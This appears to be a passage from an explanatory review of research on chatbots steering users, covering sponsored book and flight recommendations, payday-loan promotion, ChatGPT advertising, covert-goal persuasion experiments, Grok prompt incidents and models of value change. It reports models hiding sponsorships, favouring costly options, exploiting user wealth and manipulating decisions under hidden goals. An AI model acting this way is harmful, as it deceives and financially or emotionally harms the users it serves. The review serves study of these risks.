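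Sharma and colleagues found individual users who consulted Claude before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and who became distressed at the thought of reaching their message limit. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people who seemed to have no other support left. Someone in that position has an obvious reason to pay for more messages, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. The chatbot may also have been filling a gap that already existed. The scoping review also cites a study of forum posts by Replika users, in which Laestadius and colleagues found signs of emotional dependence and identified the companion's own expressions of need as something that may encourage it.

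## Do chatbots steer users towards paying sponsors?

A company's interest is unusually easy to define and measure when sponsors pay it for sales, because researchers can count how often its chatbot recommends the sponsors' products and how often people choose them. In experiments, chatbots told to promote sponsored products steered a large share of choices towards them, and few people noticed. ChatGPT now carries advertising in 89 countries, so its developer has this kind of interest, but nobody has shown that advertisers influence its answers.

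### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books it displayed to be the sponsored ones, without telling most participants. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

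Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third had the same instructions, but participants saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. The last had instructions to persuade people and to hide that it was doing so.

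Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
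| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share of choices that went to sponsored options by 34 percentage points. This increase is a fairer measure of the effect than the comparison with search, because people using the search page chose sponsored options barely more often than chance would predict. The five models did not differ significantly, so most leading models can probably sell in this way.

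The persuading chatbot praised sponsored books lavishly and linked them to the reader's stated tastes, while it added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence. It rarely made outright false claims. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot criticised or neglected the alternatives. The models chose their tactics in response to each reader, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that a biased adviser need not oversell anything. Dana's coach, for example, could steer her towards the premium plan mostly by saying little about the free running club.

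Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, because it had to avoid some of these tactics. The share of people who bought sponsored books was still 14 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot, and only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias. Noticing was the main difficulty, since about 80% of the books named by people who sensed bias in the chatbot that didn't hide its intent were sponsored.

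People chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often when the books were labelled, but the difference could be due to chance. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran a few weeks apart with different recruits, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the slant in the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias, which would make the detection score too low. More than half of the people who knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books still chose one of them.

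### Whether the buyers were worse off

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take one dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, and the versions did not differ significantly. If the chatbot had pushed people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot genuinely convinced people. This makes it harder to claim that the chatbot harmed buyers, since people it had persuaded to choose a book valued it about as much as people who had found one on the search page.

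But the test is imprecise. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book, although the catalogue's books cost $7.40 on average. Keeping the book shows that someone valued it at more than a dollar, but not whether they would have liked another book better. A small loss of that kind would be hard to detect with about 400 people in each group.

The design also kept any loss to participants small. In the chatbot versions, the software fetched the five books that best matched each request and marked one of them at random, so the chatbot usually steered people from one suitable book to another. Participants didn't pay for the book they chose, so they couldn't overpay. A real sponsor's product may suit the customer less well or cost more.

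The researchers then told participants the purpose of the experiment, showed them which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. In all three persuasion versions, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, which was roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by an insignificant 1.2 points with the search page.

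Some people evidently would have decided differently if they had known about the sponsorship. But the drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels and so already knew the chatbot was promoting books. They may have been reacting to the news that they had taken part in a study of manipulation. The hidden version was designed to steer people covertly, and it is a clear case of process harm because the chatbot slanted the information they used to decide. It is unclear whether they ended up with worse books.

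### What models do when an operator only suggests a sponsor

Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to persuade people. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler instruction in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant and a system prompt suggesting that the assistant prioritise certain airlines, whose flights earned the booking company a commission. The prompt left the decision to the model. When a simulated customer asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much as the other.

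The customer clearly loses here, because the more expensive flight had no advantage to offset its price. Even so, 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

The models also treated customers differently depending on how wealthy they seemed from details in their requests, such as their occupation. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of apparently well-off customers and 48.6% of apparently poor ones. This difference is perhaps easier to excuse because a few hundred dollars matters less to someone rich, but the rich customer still gets nothing for the money. A system that charges people according to what they seem able to pay could also do so far more precisely if they had confided in it for months. Dana, for example, has probably told her coach what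 she earns, because she is deciding whether to leave her job.

Some models recommended the sponsored flight even when the customer couldn't afford it. When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. When the customer could afford neither, the average was 31.5%.

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they left out its price in 21% of cases on average, though most leading models almost never did this. They concealed the sponsorship much more often, in 65% of cases on average. GPT-5.1 failed to mention it 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 98% of the time, although Claude had been among the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements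 about the flights themselves, so these replies would have passed a fact-check, even though such omissions could breach US rules on deceptive advertising.

In one test, a student asked a study assistant for help with a mathematics problem. The system prompt encouraged the model to promote paid homework services if the student needed them. Every model solved the problem, so the student no longer needed a service, but Grok 4.1 Fast still advertised a service in 47% of its replies and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 25%. GPT-5.1 never did.

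Operators have a legitimate interest in selling their own products, and a clerk in a travel agency may favour the agency's partners. But customers usually know that the clerk works for the agency, and they may not expect similar favouritism from an assistant that seems to be comparing flights on their behalf. The models were also not simply obeying the operator, because the instruction left room to refuse and some models often did.

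Operators can change this behaviour to some extent. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, although many still did so at rates well above zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, at rates that often exceeded 90%. A developer or operator that wanted to protect customers would therefore have to test its instructions.

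No real customers took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. The study shows what an operator could get these models to do, but it provides no evidence that any booking site gives them such instructions.

### Asking for a comparison first

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests on ten open models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models that Wu and colleagues had also used. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. All ten open models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off, though the difference was statistically clear in only three.

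In a separate test of GPT-3.5, raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, but raising the company's commission from 1% to 20% of the fare made almost no difference.

Maier and colleagues then tested what a customer could do about the steering by adding one of four short requests to the customer's message and leaving the hidden instructions unchanged.

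| Request added by the customer | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

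The customer's last request was about thirty tokens long, or a couple of dozen words, and it almost eliminated the steering. With GPT-4o, it reduced sponsored recommendations to zero, whereas a system prompt from the operator telling the model to serve only the customer reduced them from 45% to 26%.

The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests. The request that worked best also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone had brought the rate down to 2.4% in the open models. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without the rule. The request works because the customer can say in advance what makes one flight better than another, and because the model has been given both flights. Dana could use the same approach to buy running shoes. It would help her less to decide whether she still needs a coach, since she may not know what to compare. The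 table also won't include any option that the operator has kept from the model.

The exact percentages in the replication also depend heavily on which model is used to read each reply and judge which flight it recommends. For the same replies from the open models, GPT-4o counted 47% as sponsored recommendations, an open model counted 65% and GPT-4o-mini counted 71%. In an early attempt, a technical limit cut off the judging model before it could answer, and the apparent rate fell to 4.7%. With the comparison request, the rate stayed below 2% whichever model was the judge. The finding that models often favour sponsors and that customers can prevent it is therefore more reliable than any ranking of models a few points apart.

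### Payday loans

Both teams also tested whether models would promote a product likely to hurt the buyer. A simulated user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans. In the test by Wu and colleagues, nine of ten models suggested these lenders at least 60% of the time, while the tenth, Claude Opus 4.5, almost never did. The prompt told models to promote the lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit, so a model could decline without disobeying.

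Maier and colleagues found even higher rates. The two OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. They note that a comparison table is unlikely to help, because someone in financial distress can't shop around.

However, these counts come from a keyword search that treated a reply as promotion if it named one of the lenders or contained a phrase such as "payday loan". A reply that said "avoid payday loans" would have counted as promotion. The researchers read 30 replies, found no such errors, and estimated that they affected fewer than 2% of cases, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Even a correction of that size would leave the promotion rate well above 80%. The search also can't distinguish an enthusiastic recommendation from a loan listed as a last resort with its costs explained, and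 those would affect a desperate borrower very differently.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late October it was selling them in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its annualized advertising revenue was $1 billion at the end of August. Only adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see ads, and free users can opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day.

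An ad normally appears below ChatGPT's answer, with a label and a visual boundary. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that separate systems choose the ad and write the answer. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries to find possible ads, and a language model also reads the chat and suggests some. The user's past chats can also affect the choice if personalisation is on. Advertisers then compete in an auction that takes account of relevance as well as price, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. They can ask the system to aim for views, clicks or actions such as purchases.

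OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It also promises that the company will not optimise ChatGPT for time spent and will put users' trust ahead of revenue. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT could prioritize sponsored content as part of ad strategy* had relayed a second-hand claim that OpenAI might give sponsored content preferential treatment in ChatGPT's answers. The published promise rules that out.

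If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT's ads are more like the neutral bookselling chatbot than the persuasive one. Merely listing sponsored books first had little effect on what people chose. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiment picked its sponsored books at random, whereas OpenAI matches ads to what the user is discussing. Early results suggest that the ads sell things. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) relays a measurement firm's estimate that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than through search advertising. That estimate isn't evidence about whether the answers above the ads steer users towards sponsors.

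WeightWatchers also shows how close these ads can come to self-improvement. When the tests began, OpenAI excluded ads from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The company also says it keeps ads away from people who seem emotionally vulnerable. Yet someone asking for a light dinner recipe may be trying to lose weight, and someone asking for a running plan may be trying to cope with a divorce. The software has to classify which of these conversations are suitable for an ad.

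In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing Sponsored Agents, a newer format that is closer to active persuasion. When people click on a business's ad, they can talk to a chatbot sponsored by that business. If Dana clicks on an ad for a gym, for example, she can ask the gym's own agent questions. She knows who is paying, so this is not covert steering. But people who knew that the bookselling chatbot was promoting certain titles still followed its advice more than half the time, so knowing about the sponsor may not protect her much. No published experiment has measured how Sponsored Agents affect their users.

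### What outsiders can check

Researchers can see whether ads carry labels, where they appear and who gets them. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) use a large-scale analysis to examine who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. Outsiders could also ask ChatGPT the same questions many times from accounts with and without ads, and compare how often the answers mention advertisers' products. A consistent difference would be a warning sign if the accounts used the same model.

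Finding no difference would be less informative, because a model trained to favour certain products could do so in every account, including those without ads. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users cannot audit answers for subtle favouritism without access to the training data or the process of fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour. Separating the two systems doesn't rule out steering either, because an answer could make an ad more attractive without naming the advertiser, for instance by suggesting a meal kit where a recipe would do. Whether training rewards such answers depends on the reward signal, which OpenAI controls and outsiders can't inspect.

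In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This suggests that the ads don't annoy people, but it cannot show that the answers are independent. In the book experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was steering them.

Even a complete transcript may not reveal steering, because an assistant can influence a choice through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers who each had fixed, private preferences. One model asked a shopper which of two features mattered more, and another used the answer to recommend one of two products, without knowing which had a sponsor. When the first model was told to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the sponsored product's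 share of recommendations rose from 40% to 70% across 40 cases.

Dana's coach could do the same by asking whether she cares more about detailed plans or daily reminders, and never asking about cost. If she honestly answers that she wants detailed plans, the premium plan looks like a sensible recommendation. In Li's test, a model reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations and rated every recommendation as consistent with what the shopper had said, although five of the shoppers had ended up with a clearly worse option. When asked separately, the model flagged that the questions had left out an important trade-off.

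Li's shoppers were artificial, and the harmful instruction was explicit. When the questioner was told only that the platform would benefit from the sale of one product, its questions didn't change any choices. In the flight tests, by contrast, a mild suggestion was often enough, perhaps because those models made the recommendation themselves. An auditor of a real service would also lack Li's record of what each shopper wanted before the assistant asked its first question.

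## Can a chatbot with a hidden goal change what people believe and decide?

Readers in the bookselling experiment had little reason to care which book they picked. People hold firmer views about politics, money and their own relationships, but chatbots with hidden goals have shifted those too. A single conversation can have a sizeable effect, but most of it fades within months. Nobody has measured how much an AI coach or companion with a hidden goal could influence someone over a year of conversations.

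### Nine experiments on policy, money and health

In the broadest test, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or compared two invented health supplements.

Each person first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side, without using AI. The rest chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting people to put more money into the risky fund, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics. Another version had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive people or make things up.

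The table combines the three countries. "Switched sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the chatbot.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides on an investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides on a supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
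| Gave up bonus money for a political donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked bonus money on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot told to manipulate multiplied the odds of switching by 3.4 for investments, 2.1 for policies and 1.4 for supplements, compared with the cards. The cards were one-sided too, so these figures measure only how much a conversation adds to the influence of biased reading. Part of the difference may be harmless. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking through the investments may have helped people engage with the details.

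The effects on actions were smaller. The petitions, charities and products were fictitious, but participants believed they were real and that their bonuses were at stake. Both chatbots clearly increased petition signing and investing. The differences in donations and supplement purchases could be due to chance.

The chatbot did worst on health, where the version with only a covert goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. This isn't good evidence that health advice is safe from manipulation, because participants found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly as a result of its safety training, and the cards were made to look like reviews from other users. Results for Indian participants also differed from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. King (2026), writing for DeepMind in *Protecting people from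 harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

Many participants thought the chatbot was trying to help them. People in the investment experiments rated how strongly they agreed that its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves, and the average was 3.8 out of 5, where 5 meant strong agreement.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

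Akbulut and colleagues had another model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the chatbot given only a covert goal. Yet the two chatbots were about equally good at changing people's minds on policy.

Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. People were less likely to change their views in conversations that included these appeals, and more likely to change them when the chatbot maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and a chatbot may use guilt mainly with people who are already resisting it. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

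A one-sided conversation can also persuade people without any of these tactics, because the chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up and, like the bookselling chatbot, say little in favour of the alternatives.

The count is approximate. The model that did the counting was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set made up mostly of difficult cases.

In simulated conversations, the researchers also tested a version with no covert goal that was told only to help the person decide. This version used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% for the version with a covert goal and 64.5% for the version that was also instructed to manipulate. An operator could therefore cause manipulation just by giving a model a covert goal, although in the experiments with people, the goal often made more difference than the manipulation.

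### Steering people towards a bad choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people problems with one good option and three harmful ones, whereas both investment funds in the DeepMind study were reasonable choices. In the financial problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker, the harmful options included a product that didn't exist and a cheap one with a costly subscription. The emotional problems included a conflict with a close friend, and the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

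Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The neutral chatbot tried to help the user. The manipulative chatbot had a hidden scoring system that awarded 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the good one. A third chatbot had the same scoring system and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

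| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with taught strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful financial choices (35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the manipulative one), but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

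Giving the chatbot a list of strategies did not lead more people to harmful options. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because even the chatbot without the list had each participant's personality traits and was instructed to consider the weaknesses they implied. DeepMind's chatbot with only a covert goal is better evidence, since it was not instructed to manipulate.

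Between 76% and 87% of participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the financial problems, 13.2% of those who used the manipulative chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9% of those who used the one that had been taught strategies. Fewer than 10% mentioned such signs in the emotional problems, which are closer to what people discuss with a companion. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious.

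The problems were hypothetical and the products had no brand names, so participants had little to lose by following the chatbot. Someone who has quarrelled with a real friend knows far more about the situation than the participants did and may be harder to influence.

### Facts, tailoring and training

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far the conversations moved people's agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

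| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Told to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Given information about the user | 0.4 |
| Open models: best of at least 12 drafts, chosen by a model trained to predict persuasion | 2.3 |
| Commercial models: same method | 0.6 |
| Ten times the computing power used in training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

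The chatbots persuaded people more by giving them information than by tailoring messages to them. They were most persuasive when they made many claims that could in principle be checked, and the number of these claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions. Other approaches, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values, were less persuasive than providing information.

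Training can matter even more. The two versions of GPT-4o were of similar size, and the researchers attribute the 3.5-point difference to changes in OpenAI's later training. A developer can therefore make every product built on a model more persuasive, even if no operator changes its instructions. The draft-selection method is much like the one Chai used, but it selects for changed opinions instead of engagement. It made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

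The weak effect of tailoring is only partly reassuring about coaches and companions. The chatbots had at most a person's initial opinion, the reasons they gave for it and a few details such as age and political party. Dana's coach has far more information about her, including which arguments have worked on her before. Facts about immigration policy are also much the same for everyone, but a good reason for Dana to leave her job may be irrelevant to anyone else.

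Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version. The most persuasive combinations of model and method moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

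The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Models that produce more claims may run out of true ones. Listeners are unlikely to catch the errors, though. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments in which the share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt the speaker had lied or made things up.

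### Changing a mind and prompting an action

A company may care more about whether a user renews a subscription than about what the user believes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The two experiments involved 14,779 adults in the UK. Compared with conversations on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

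The methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, and neither differs reliably from zero. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate link. But the prompt to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. It raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the chatbot combine techniques, including emotional appeals and warnings about future regret.

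The effect on signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause. If Dana is already tempted by the premium plan, a coach may therefore only have to get her to act, without convincing her that the plan is worth the money.

### Slants in tools that people use for something else

The chatbots in these political experiments were instructed to persuade, and participants were there to discuss an issue. People can also encounter a slant while getting help with something else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

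*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, in which 2,582 people wrote about topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an AI assistant suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people's opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence.

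*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Writers accepted only the ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions determined which ideas they considered. Dana could agree with every sentence in a letter her coach helps her draft and still leave out points she would have thought of on her own.

A chatbot can also sway people by changing how it frames a topic. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, without knowing which, before giving an opinion or dividing money among four areas of government. A few messages with a biased chatbot were enough to sway them, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025).

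In all of these studies, the researchers deliberately introduced the slant. The evidence on slants that models pick up in ordinary training is mixed. Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that models told to argue for one side moved attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with the same models talking naturally. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

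But a study of history summaries, described by Dolan (2026), found that ordinary chatbot answers could subtly shift readers' opinions, although the summaries were accurate and the questions that produced them were neutral. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports the researchers' explanation that biases acquired in training affect how a model frames events. Together, these results suggest that an accidental slant affects each person much less than a deliberate instruction does, though it could reach everyone who uses the model.

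### When instructions changed Grok's political answers

Changes to a public chatbot's instructions have altered its political answers. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

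In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement on X that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed a software update, active for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. Grok was instructed not to worry about offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. xAI concluded that these instructions had led Grok to set aside its values to engage users.

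xAI called the first two changes unauthorised and the third a mistake. Those are the company's own explanations, but the incidents don't show that it planned to steer its users, and nobody measured whether users' opinions changed. The failures in May and July were obvious to anyone reading the replies. An instruction to leave out certain sources is harder to notice, and users caught the one in February because they could get Grok to reveal its prompt.

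### How long the effects last

Political campaigns rarely change many minds, so it is reasonable to doubt that chatbots can do much better. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study of more than 2,000 people in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points towards her. People with settled views resist persuasion, and most are unlikely to spend their time arguing with a chatbot.

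Still, AI is now more persuasive in writing than skilled people are. Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with experts, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters researched the issues in advance and competed for cash prizes, but the AI moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more. Its advantage over debaters who were later coached disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, which suggests that it won by supplying more information.

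Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. The AI also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

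These figures mostly describe what remains of a single conversation, whereas a coach talks to its user every week. Suppose each weekly session moves Dana's opinion by $e$ points and a fraction $\rho$ of the accumulated shift survives to the next session. After many sessions, the total approaches

$$\frac{e}{1-\rho}$$

If 40% of a shift survives a month and it fades at a steady rate, about 81% survives each week. A coach that moved a user by one point in each weekly session would eventually keep her about five points from where she started. That assumes every session works as well as the first. If later sessions only restored what had faded, the total would never exceed one point. No experiment shows which case is more realistic, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

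Their participants were also paid to take part and didn't know whoever was persuading them, so the results are limited evidence about a coach that Dana chose and has come to trust. She may be more open to its advice, or quicker to notice when it changes.

For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether the effect lasts. If the coach persuades Dana to resign on Friday, she may have changed her mind by spring, but she will already have left the job.

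## How can help be told from manipulation when the aim is to change the person?

A good teacher and a successful manipulator can both leave a person changed and grateful, so neither the change nor the user's later approval is enough to tell whether the user was manipulated. The changes can go deeper than an opinion about a policy or a product. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots made some people's moral judgements stricter and other people's more lenient, and the shifts persisted for 14 days. That is too short a period to show a permanent change in anyone's values, but a two-week shift could still affect how someone treats a colleague or a partner.

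### Scoring a change by old and new values

Developers usually train a model as though each user had one fixed set of preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, $\theta_t$ is a person's state of mind at time $t$, including values, beliefs and mood, and $s_t$ is the rest of the situation. The AI's action $a_t$ can change both. Each state of mind has its own scoring rule, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t)$, so the same action can score well by a person's new values and badly by their old ones. The researchers call a case normatively ambiguous if no way for the AI to behave is best by every set of values the person could come to hold.

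Suppose Dana's coach can either leave her values alone or shift them so that she cares more about adventure and less about a secure job. Judged by her initial values, each month in which the coach leaves her alone scores 5, and each month in which it shifts her values scores 2. Judged by the shifted values, the scores are 3 and 8. The shift takes effect after the first month. Without the coach, her values would stay as they are.

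In the table, $\theta_0$ denotes her initial values and $\theta_H$ her final values. $P_0$ is the probability that she would hold particular values in a given month without the AI. $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of a way of behaving $\pi$, judged by the values $\theta$, and $\pi_0$ means doing nothing.

| Criterion | Rule | What the coach does |
|---|---|---|
| Initial values | Maximise $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t)$ | Leaves her alone (5 a month against 2) |
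| Final values | Maximise $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t)$ | Shifts her (8 a month against 5) |
| Values at each moment | Maximise $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$ | Leaves her alone over one month (5 against 2), shifts her over three (18 against 15) |
| Values she would have had without the AI | Maximise $\sum_t \sum_\theta P_0(\theta_t = \theta)\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t)$ | Leaves her alone (5 a month against 2) |
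| Agreement among all her possible selves | Require $U_\theta(\pi) \geq U_\theta(\pi_0)$ for every $\theta$ | Leaves her alone, because her initial values reject the shift |

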